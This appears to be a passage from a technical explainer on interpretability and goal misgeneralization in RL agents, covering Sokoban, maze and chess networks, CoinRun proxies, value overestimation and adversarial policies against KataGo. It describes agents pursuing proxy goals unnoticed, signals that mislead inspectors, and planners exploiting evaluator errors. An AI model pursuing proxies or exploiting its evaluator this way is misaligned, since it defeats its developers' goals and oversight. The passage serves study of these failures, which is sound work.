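The account still has gaps. Removing the long-term memory of the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, but removing it from the other 37 channels also cut the share by 10.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent one square sometimes changes its plan. They found the same kinds of channels and connections in four more networks with the same design, so the result isn't specific to one training run. Other designs may solve Sokoban differently.

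### Something like a value function

Bush and colleagues inferred that the agent evaluates its plans because they saw it drop bad ones, not because they found an internal score. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and compare the path channels to a Q-function. Targets produce positive activations and obstacles produce negative ones. Both spread along routes, and the network picks the route with the stronger activation.

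However, the activations don't behave like predictions of return. Each step in this version of Sokoban reduces the reward by 0.1, so a route with 13 pushes should score at least 0.6 less than one with 7. The researchers set up a level with two such routes and started the network with both plans missing only two squares. It chose the longer route. When the longer plan was missing three squares and the shorter plan two, it chose the shorter route.

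The agent normally takes short routes because its planning process completes them sooner. If both ends of a route grow by one square per update, a route of 7 pushes takes three updates and a route of 13 takes six, by which time the agent has usually chosen the shorter one. The preference comes from this timing and isn't stored as a number that someone could read. An inspector who treated these activations as Q-values would wrongly conclude that the agent has no preference for short routes.

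Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a mesa-optimizer with a learned value function. The term "value function" seems to fit only loosely, since the activations rank moves without predicting reward. The network also has an ordinary critic, which shares its layers with the policy. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the critic estimates the return by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the critic's output depends on the policy's plan, and an inspector who read only the critic would get a one-number summary of a plan that is fully visible in the path channels.

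### A maze network with two goals

The Sokoban plans led to the targets, as the designers intended. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network whose goal was less clear. Other researchers had trained it with PPO to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese in the 5×5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

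Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after accounting for walking distance. This suggests that its choice depends partly on how near the cheese looks.

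They then studied a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels and 32,768 activations. They identified 11 channels by eye that had high activations at the position of the cheese. To test these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. If the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the most likely action at the split changed in 11% of cases. If it was in a different place, the action changed in 40% of cases. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

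When the researchers set a single activation in one of these channels to +5.5, the agent often ignored the real cheese and walked to the matching part of the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better. In 13×13 mazes, the average probability of each correct step on the direct route to the chosen square was 0.647 with the single edit and 0.695 with all 11 channels edited. The chance of following a whole route is much lower, only about 3% for ten steps with a probability of 0.695 each.

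The edits often failed when the chosen square was far from the usual route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. The researchers also tried a broader edit, based on the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting that difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. In a similar edit for the top-right corner, adding the difference attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away.

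Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representing a goal, but the channels could equally represent a belief about where the cheese is. Changing that belief would send a cheese-seeking agent to the wrong place, even if the channels weren't what made it seek cheese. Two results fit this reading. Subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the agent, and the agent sometimes ignored the edited position just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. Another part of the network seems to determine whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner, and that is the part an inspector would most need to find.

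*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) separates an agent's beliefs from its goals by first reading the agent's internal map of a grid, then judging its actions against that map. An agent that misses its goal because its map is wrong may still be pursuing the goal sensibly.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that works much like AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues switched off the engine's search and examined its network of about 109 million parameters to find out whether the policy had learned to look ahead by itself.

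They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, then its activations for h4 should matter to the knight move, even though nothing happens on h4 until two moves later. (A move here is one player's turn.)

The researchers tested this by activation patching. They ran the network on a slightly changed board where the best move was different, then copied the activations for one square into a run on the original board. In layer 10, copying the square of the player's second move, h4 in the example, lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the square that differed between the boards and the one the first move goes to, no other square lowered the log-odds by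 more than 0.55.

They also found a component that often carries information from the later square back to the earlier one. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting a single number in that component to zero lowered the log-odds by over 1.5. A probe predicted the later move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found weaker traces of the fifth and seventh moves. In puzzles with two lines of play that were about equally good, disrupting a later move in one line often made the network favour the other. This suggests that the network considers alternatives, but Cruz couldn't determine whether it plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

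Even real look-ahead may not determine the network's move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) applied the network's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move each layer would produce. It found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer produced the correct move but the final output didn't. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, and a probe could predict the later move with up to 79% accuracy. But 87.3% of the puzzles required a sacrifice, and the last layers increasingly favoured safe moves.

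To test whether this preference for safety was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues edited the activations to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. The edited network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network failed 129 puzzles it had solved before. An inspector who found the look-ahead and assumed the network would follow it would have predicted the wrong move in thousands of positions.

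The network's value output did better, rating the position after the correct move above the position after the policy's move in 97.0% of these puzzles. The comparison slightly favors the value output, because it evaluated the board after each move, while the policy had to choose beforehand. Still, the result suggests a way to find a policy's mistakes with little compute, by simulating its preferred moves and checking whether the value function also rates its top choice highest. The usefulness of this check depends on how often the value function rates another move higher even when the policy is right.

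### Goals that nobody thought to look for

In all these cases, the researchers had a good idea what to look for. Bush and colleagues chose their two concepts before they trained a probe, Mini and colleagues knew that the agent had been trained to find cheese, and Jenner and colleagues already had the solutions to the puzzles. None of these methods would have revealed a goal that nobody had thought of. Board games and mazes also make the search easier, because the activations line up with squares that a person can see, and few other tasks have such a layout. The networks were also small compared with large language models.

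Researchers can look for features without naming them first. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* did this with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers still had to match those features to something they understood, in this case the connections between cells of a maze. A goal can be hard to detect even when researchers know what it is. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a network learned to predict goal-directed behaviour without being told the goals, and probes for the current subgoal reached only about 50% accuracy in its deeper layers.

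A plan can also fit several goals. The Sokoban agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it put on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and its plans led boxes to targets. It might be pursuing filled targets, finished levels or something else that always accompanied them in training. The arrows on the board would look the same in each case, so to tell these goals apart, an inspector would need levels where they require different moves.

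## How to test whether an agent has learned the wrong goal

To find out which of several goals an agent is pursuing, an inspector can put it in situations where those goals call for different actions. The work starts with a list of everything that went along with reward in training. For the corridor agent that always walks right, the list has the goal, the right-hand end and distance from the wall. Two new corridors, with the agent starting in the middle of each, are enough to tell these apart:

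| Test corridor | Seeks the goal | Seeks the right-hand end | Avoids the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal at the left end, wall at the right end | Left | Right | Left |
| Goal and wall both at the right end | Right | Right | Left |

An agent that goes left in the top corridor and right in the bottom one behaves as if it is seeking the goal. An agent with a different goal could make the same two moves, so the test can mislead if that goal is missing from the list of candidates.

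An agent that earns little reward in a new environment may have the wrong goal, or it may simply be lost. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two by comparing two explanations of the path h that the agent took. Either it was pursuing some reward function R, or it was a "device" d, a fixed rule that reacts to whatever is in front of it:

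$$P_{\text{agent}}(h) = \sum_R P(h \mid R)\,P(R), \qquad P_{\text{device}}(h) = \sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d)$$

One definition counts an agent's behavior as goal misgeneralization if its reward is low and its path is more probable if it is pursuing a goal than if it isn't. In a 20×20 grid, a formula comparing these two explanations gave a probability of over 99.9% that scripted paths leading straight to the goal's old location were goal-directed. It gave about 7% for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorized route. The formula's sums quickly become too large to compute in bigger environments, so in practice researchers check whether the agent still avoids obstacles and gets somewhere efficiently.

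### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged enemies and pits, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Much of this doesn't show in the raw score. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in a paper also called *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that just moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it had learned to seek the coin. They think the trained agent may have done slightly better because it was better at staying alive. In one level it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall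 while the coin lay behind it.

Langosco and colleagues used a better baseline, an invisible coin. It measures how often a competent agent would hit the coin's position by accident, which a random jumper can't show because it dies too often. Their agents missed the real coin slightly less often than the invisible one, so they may have been weakly attracted to it.

### Where the actor and critic disagreed

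The same agents also had critics, which Langosco and colleagues tested separately. They collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, and compared the values the critic gave them. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. So the critic had also learned a proxy, which looked like the actor's.

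To see whether the two proxies were the same, they made the end wall passable. The critic's value peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall and fell once it had gone through. An agent acting on those values would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, the actor kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor's proxy was moving right, while the critic's was being at the wall. Inferring the goal from the critic would have given the wrong prediction every time, even though the actor and critic shared most of their network.

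The critic's peak may reflect a forecast of reward rather than a goal. In training, each episode ended at the coin beside the wall, so reward was closest there and a good forecast should have been highest there. The critic never had to predict anything from beyond the wall, so its low values there may just be poor estimates, which a PPO actor does not have to follow. Critics also store details of individual levels that help them forecast, which makes their values in a changed level even harder to interpret.

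An earlier version of this work tried to answer the question with attribution instead. The team found that the published CoinRun agent whose critic had seemed to respond to coins ignored moved coins, just as their own agents did. Moved coins generally no longer received positive attribution, and no single feature seemed to detect coins regardless of position.

Jacob Hilton, who had led the original interpretability study, agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he had doubts about the attribution results. The published agent had trained on an older version of CoinRun with slightly different graphics, so the test images were less familiar to it than the team realized. The team had also used the modified levels both to choose features and to measure their attribution, so a coin feature that still had some influence on the value could have been too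 weak to be chosen. Hilton suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and measuring their attribution on the modified ones.

Even if a coin feature really had lost attribution, the reason could be either that the early layers responded less to a coin in an odd place or that the later layers gave the same response less weight in the value. Hilton expected a mixture of both. The pictures that represent a feature can also mislead, because they show only the cases that activate it most. One feature's pictures all contained buzzsaws, although the feature often responded to platforms without buzzsaws. Comparing the 950 images avoids most of these problems, since it needs only the critic's output.

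Sometimes the policy is easier to read than the value function. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision-tree policy trained in a small grid where the goal and the lava never moved. The tree's rules solved that layout, but a reader could see that they didn't amount to seeking the goal. The researchers then tested this on layouts with the goal and lava in new places. A tree of that size is much easier to read than a CoinRun network, though.

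### Proxies that are hard to guess

In CoinRun, the end of the level is an obvious candidate for the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues ran another experiment, Keys and Chests, in which the agent earned reward for opening chests and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When they reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, though half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory.

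They also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n=102), which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and found another explanation. The agent receives an image as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is bright in both the red and the green grid. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by using only one of those two grids. If it uses the green grid, a red line is nearly invisible to it, and a green line looks like the yellow line it was trained to find.

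When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line to the yellow gem, while others still preferred the gem. The agents differed only in their random seed, which set their initial weights and training levels. The choice of colour grid only partly explained their preferences, since an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for only about half of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was both highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

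These results make it risky to test one agent and release another, even if both came from the same training code. Interpreting the results also required a baseline, because an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object on its way about 20% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore counted reaching an object first in 80% of levels as a full preference.

Earlier training can leave proxies behind as well. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 PPO agents to find an object of a certain shape and colour, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects and fitted a single score per object for each agent. For 89.73% of the pairs held out from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, although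 nothing in training required such consistent choices.

The researchers predict an object's score from the training history by adding up a number for each of its features. In a simplified version, training raises the score of the current goal to a fixed target, say 4, and splits the increase equally between its features. Training on a red diamond gives 2 to red and 2 to diamond. If the agent then trains on a red cross, the cross already scores 2 for being red, so it needs only 2 more, which raises red to 3 and cross to 1. Offered a blue diamond and a blue cross, this agent would choose the diamond more often, even though it was last trained to find a red cross.

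The real agents showed the same pattern. They still favoured features from the first stage, and when both stages shared a feature, they developed a weaker preference for the new one. The full model also allows agents to learn some features faster than others, and shape usually mattered more than colour. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, the model predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so the order had a fairly small effect overall. Each agent also had only one random seed.

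### Training on levels that separate the goals

The simplest remedy is to include some test levels in training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages helped more. Agents in a maze needed more variation. The researchers trained them to find cheese in the top right corner, then varied its position within a region around that corner. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

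Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few such levels may not be enough. Ordinary training maximizes the average return, and an agent can ignore rare levels at very little cost to its average. They propose training on the levels where the agent has the most regret, which is the gap between the best possible return in a level ℓ and the return that the policy π gets:

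$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \ell) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \ell) - V(\pi, \ell)$$

Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose worst regret is smallest, as if an adversary picked the levels.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels separate the real goal from a proxy. An agent that always pursues the proxy has an average return at most 0.01 below the optimum, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may produce it. If every level after release separates the goals, and pursuing the proxy lowers the return by more than 0.5 in each, the agent loses more than half of the highest possible return. This example fills in numbers for their first theorem, which shows that ordinary training can produce such an agent but not that it will.

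An adversary would give the same agent only separating levels, where its regret is above 0.5. The smallest possible worst-case regret is 0, because a policy that can see which level it is in could be optimal in all of them. Training that gets within 0.01 of that minimum therefore rules out this agent. In general, if training gets within ε of the minimum, the policy's average return is within ε of the best possible for any mixture of the available levels.

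The proof assumes that training can reach the separating levels and that the reward function is correct in them. If the designer never considered levels with cheese outside the corner, the reward function could be wrong in those levels too.

They tested the idea with PPO agents in three grid worlds, varying the share of separating levels from 0 to 100%. This is roughly how many ordinary training needed:

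| Environment | Proxy goal | Separating levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish that usually holds the cheese | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Less than the 2% that worked in CoinRun can be enough. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels separated the goals. One of these methods stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them again, and a more advanced one also makes small random edits to those levels. With exact regret, which the researchers could compute because the mazes were small, the editing method worked well in all three environments even when only 1 level in 100,000 separated the goals. When they allowed edits that turned ordinary levels into separating ones, it could work even if there were no separating levels at the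 start.

In most real tasks, nobody can compute the best possible return for a level, so the practical substitute is the highest return the agent has achieved there. In Keys and Chests, this made the editing method worse than ordinary training. An agent rarely does well by chance in a maze with few chests, so its best return on record is low, and the estimated regret is low too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a value network might give better estimates. But a critic like the one in CoinRun, whose values hardly depended on the coin, could be wrong about the levels the adversary needs to find.

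Armstrong and colleagues used no reward from the new levels. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, compared unlabelled images from 50 new levels with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person then picked the right function by looking at a pair of example images. After further training on that function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that maximized the average of the two. This is a promising use of human feedback, but they tested it in only one game.

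### Do value-based agents learn better goals?

A DQN agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, so it can't have the disagreement between values and actions that appeared at the passable wall. If it walked through, moving right must have had the highest Q-value. But its Q-values could still reflect the wrong goal. When the coin is always at the end of the level, "the coin is worth 10" and "the end is worth 10" predict the training rewards equally well, whether the network outputs values or action probabilities.

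The experiments above don't show which kind of agent is more likely to learn the wrong goal, because Langosco and colleagues, Ramanauskas and Şimşek, Brown and Young, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues all trained PPO agents. Brown and Young describe testing methods such as DQN as important future work.

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) did compare the two directly, on a related problem. In one of its three grid worlds, the agent gets a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of that colour at the far end. It soon learns a separate path for each colour. It can then infer the signal from its location, so it can succeed without remembering the signal. The researchers then added a patch of ice that pushed the agent from one path to the other.

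PPO agents trained on the original maze went wrong after the slip, but DQN agents handled it well, and the results were similar in the other two worlds. The difference seems to come from the training data rather than from the use of a value function. DQN trains on a store of past experience, which still contained the varied paths from early exploration, while PPO trains only on what its latest policy does. When the researchers cut the store from 100,000 steps to 10,000, DQN also got worse. Making this DQN agent take a random action 10% of the time fixed the problem. Random actions also fixed it for PPO in this maze, but not in a world where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door.

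DQN's advantage therefore seems to come from its data. This data should help when the agent's own behavior has obscured the difference between two goals. It wouldn't help in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so even a complete record of training couldn't distinguish the two.

A learned value function can also make a policy more robust during training. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) compares policy gradients weighted by the advantage with those weighted by Q. Suppose the actor and critic observe only the agent's location, and the agent reaches the door with the key 99% of the time, for a return of 1, and without it 1% of the time, for a return of 0. The critic predicts 0.99 at the door, so the advantage of opening it is 0.01 with the key and −0.99 without.

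Weighting by the advantage gives the familiar case little weight and the rare failure a lot. Weighting by Q gives the familiar case 1 and the rare failure 0, so the familiar case keeps strengthening the habit. With enough samples, both methods give the same average update, but a small batch may contain only agents with keys. In three simple environments, the agents trained with the advantage did better off their usual paths. The "agents trained with Q-values" in this paper are policy-gradient agents, so their failure isn't evidence against DQN.

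### Better planning towards the wrong goal

A model-based agent also has a world model, which may fail in a new environment. *AnyGoal* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether world models can still predict what will happen when an agent pursues a new goal. Various models had trouble with this, even when their training data had covered the relevant states and actions separately but not together. The benchmark measures only prediction, so it doesn't show what a planner with such a model would pursue if the coin moved.

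Some planners first propose a target and then plan a way to reach it. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a learned estimator predicts whether the agent can reach each proposed target, so the agent can reject some bad ones. This reduces one kind of goal misgeneralization, in which the agent pursues targets that don't exist or that it can't reach. The right-hand end of a CoinRun level is easy to reach, so such an estimator would give the agent no grounds to reject it.

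Ngo and colleagues argue that if the reward model is systematically wrong, a more accurate world model makes the planner better at reaching the wrong states.

Suppose such a planner starts in a corridor, one step from each end, with the real goal on the left. Its reward model was trained on corridors with the goal on the right, so it predicts a reward of 1 at the right end and 0 at the left. The controls vary between corridors, and the world model correctly predicts where each button leads in 60% of them. The agent presses the button it expects to move it right. In the other 40% of corridors, that button moves it left to the goal, so its average reward is 0.4. With a perfect world model, the average would fall to 0. If the reward model were correct, the same improvement would raise the average from 0.6 to 1.

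A biased reward model doesn't always have this effect. If it mostly agrees with the real reward in the new environment, better predictions may still help more than they hurt. But test scores alone can mislead, because a planner that scores 0.4 looks better aligned than one that scores 0.

When a planner fails in a separating environment, the test is worth repeating with the real simulator in place of the planner's world model. If the agent now reaches the intended goal, its predictions were at fault. If it goes to the wrong place more reliably than before, the part that scores outcomes is probably at fault. MuZero may be harder to diagnose this way, because its value function seems to make large errors on unfamiliar actions, and a perfect simulator doesn't fix those errors.

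## What goes wrong when actions are chosen by maximizing a learned value

A value function can be right on average and still lead an agent to bad actions, because the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. That estimate may be the highest because the action is good or because the value function overestimates the action's value.

Suppose an agent has ten actions, all with a true value of 0. Its estimates contain independent random errors that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54. The agent expects 1.54 and gets 0. This is called maximization bias, and it grows with the number of actions:

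| Actions, all worth 0 | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows the same growth for a single Q-learning update. It also shows that the errors can come from any source, including random rewards and a network that fits the data imperfectly.

In this example the bias does no harm, because every action is worthless. It would do harm if the agent also had an eleventh action, whose true value of 1 it knew exactly. The agent would take that action only if all ten errors were below 1, which happens 18% of the time. The other 82% of the time, it would take a worthless action with a higher estimate. Unfamiliar actions usually have the least accurate estimates, so they are the most likely to be chosen because of an overestimate.

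PPO is less exposed, because neither its actor nor its critic's training targets take a maximum over Q-values.

### How the error reaches earlier states

An action that leads to the state with ten worthless actions has a true value of 0, but its Q-learning target uses the highest of those ten estimates, so the target averages 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) explains that this inflated value then raises the targets of the states before it.

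If the ten actions in each state have their own errors, the average overestimate of a state's best action is 1.54 in the last state, 1.54 + 0.9 × 1.54 = 2.92 one step earlier, and 4.17 one step before that. It approaches 15.4 in states many steps from the end. The overestimate is usually smaller in real training, because an agent that tries an overrated action gets a worse result than it predicted and lowers its estimate.

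In the corridor, a fairly small bias can change what the agent does. Suppose the agent overestimates the next state's best value by c each time, which raises the target by γc. Entering the goal has no next state, so its Q-value stays at 1. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a 1993 proof by Thrun and Schwartz that Q-learning then fails to find the best policy if

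$$\gamma > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

With γ = 0.9, the corridor agent fails once c exceeds 0.11. At c = 0.2, the Q-value of every action that stays inside the corridor converges to 1.8, because 0.9 × (1.8 + 0.2) = 1.8. Entering the goal is worth only 1, so the agent walks back and forth forever. With γ = 0.99, a c of just over 0.01 is enough to cause this failure.

Inferring a reward function from these Q-values would give a reward of 1.8 − 0.9 × 1.8 = 0.18 for every step inside the corridor. Walking would seem to be rewarded in itself, when the Q-values only overestimate the return that follows. Comparing the predicted returns with the actual ones would reveal the mistake, since no return in the corridor exceeds 1.

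### Double Q-learning and conservative methods

Double Q-learning trains two Q-functions on different samples. One picks the best next action and the other evaluates it:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q_B\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a')\big)$$

In the ten-action example, A selects the action whose value it overestimates most. B's error for that action is independent of A's, so B's estimate averages 0, the correct value.

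*The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (2020) compares Q-learning with Double Q-learning in a small game. Going right ends the game, while going left leads to one of several further states and has no advantage. Early in training, Q-learning was very likely to go left, but Double Q-learning didn't have this problem. The difference in bias faded with more training.

*Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) points out that double Q-learning can also make values too low. In the eleven-action example, A picks the good action only 18% of the time, so B's estimate of A's choice averages 0.18, although the best action is worth 1. That average accurately predicts what A's choice will earn, but A still usually chooses a bad action. Double Q-learning keeps inflated estimates out of the training targets, but the agent still acts on its highest estimate.

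Double DQN, the version of Double Q-learning for neural networks, picks the action with the current network and evaluates it with an older copy. The two networks share many errors, which may explain why *Deep Double Q-learning* describes the improvement as partial.

Another remedy is to train several critics and use the lowest estimate for each action. TD3 does this with two critics, and Maxmin Q-learning does it with any number. If the critics' errors are independent, the average overestimate in the ten-action example falls from 1.54 with one critic to 0.67 with two, 0.26 with three and about 0 with four. With more than four, the estimates become too low. If all the critics make the same mistake, taking the lowest estimate doesn't help.

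Overestimates are a bigger problem in offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour. It can't try an overrated action and find out that it is bad. Conservative Q-learning therefore adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\,Q(s,a)\Big]$$

The first term is close to the highest Q-value in the state, and the second is the average Q-value of the actions in the record. The number α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the record contains only steps to the right, with a Q-value of 1, and the network's estimate for stepping left, which has no data behind it, is 2. The penalty pushes the Q-value of stepping left down and that of stepping right up. The recorded rewards pull the estimate for stepping right towards 1 again, but no data raises the estimate for stepping left, so stepping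 right eventually ranks higher.

This makes the agent's choices safer, but it also makes its values harder to interpret, because a low Q-value may now mean either that an action is bad or only that it was rare in the recorded data.

### How opponents beat superhuman Go programs

Random errors are one problem, and an opponent can also search for errors. KataGo, a very strong open-source Go program, combines a policy, a value estimate and search, much as AlphaZero does.

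Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The attacker still loses to human amateurs.

The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move:

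| KataGo's visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million, it needs more than an hour per move on a good home computer. (The last two rows come from only 50 games each.)

KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games.

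These results show that a value function can be excellent in ordinary games but badly wrong in positions an opponent can reach. KataGo lost every game when it played from its policy alone, so the results don't show that a policy would be safer. More search helped, probably because KataGo searches with the real rules of Go. The further it looks ahead, the more likely its search is to reach the capture instead of relying on an estimate.

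### Attempts to defend KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's official training started a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The new networks soon beat the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether these networks could also beat new attackers. They also tried two other defences. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network.

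| Defence | New attack | Program's visits | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
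| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing.

The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the attacker that won 65% of games at 4,096 visits won only 27% at 65,536. The win rate of the separately trained attacker in the fifth row fell from 81% to 4% when its victim used 4,096 visits, but training that attacker had taken less than 5% of the computing power used to train its victim. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power, but each defended program lost to a newly trained attacker.

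In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work, KataGo's developer explains that rings rarely appear when KataGo plays itself and come in a huge number of variations. What the network learns from ordinary positions doesn't carry over well enough, so many weaknesses remain and each attacker settles on one or two. The gift attack has a different cause. The rule against repetition almost never matters, and the network seems to have learned to ignore it. That mistake affects both the policy and the value estimate, but search fixes it more easily because it is only two or three moves deep.

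KataGo began switching its self-play to transformer networks in August 2026. These networks are stronger, but the vision transformer's losses suggest that changing the type of network alone won't remove the weakness.

### The argument against searching for highly rated plans

In Go, the opponent finds the evaluator's mistakes. Some AI safety researchers argue that a capable planner would find such mistakes without an opponent, and that developers therefore shouldn't build agents whose aim is to find plans that a learned evaluator rates highly.

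Suppose we want an AI to make diamonds. One part proposes plans, and another, the evaluator, estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the AI chooses plans only for their high estimates, a plan that makes many diamonds has no advantage over one that the evaluator mistakenly scores just as high. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and the evaluator must not badly overrate any plan that the AI can find. A simple goal doesn't make this much easier, because the evaluator still has to score all those plans. The AI doesn't need to tamper with the evaluator, because a misleading plan gets its high score as soon as the AI considers it.

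The danger of maximizing a learned value depends on the kind of errors the evaluator makes. Suppose the plans' true values and the evaluator's errors both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-rated of ten plans then has an estimated value of 2.2 and a true value of 1.1, and the best-rated of a million has an estimated value of 6.9 and a true value of 3.4. The estimate averages twice the true value however many plans are searched, but searching more plans still finds better ones.

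Now suppose that the evaluator gives one plan in 100,000 a score of 100 when its true value is −10. A search through ten plans will include such a plan about once in 10,000 searches, while a search through a million plans will almost always include one and pick it. The argument against these agents is convincing if evaluators make rare, large errors like these, and the Go results show that at least one very strong evaluator does.

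The proposed alternative is an agent that cares about diamonds instead of the estimate. It would still compare plans, much as someone might choose among three holidays by how enjoyable each sounds. That person may overrate one, but they aren't searching for the description that would most overwhelm their judgement. An agent that understood its own thinking would also try to avoid being fooled, because being fooled leads to fewer diamonds.

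### Is the alternative any safer?

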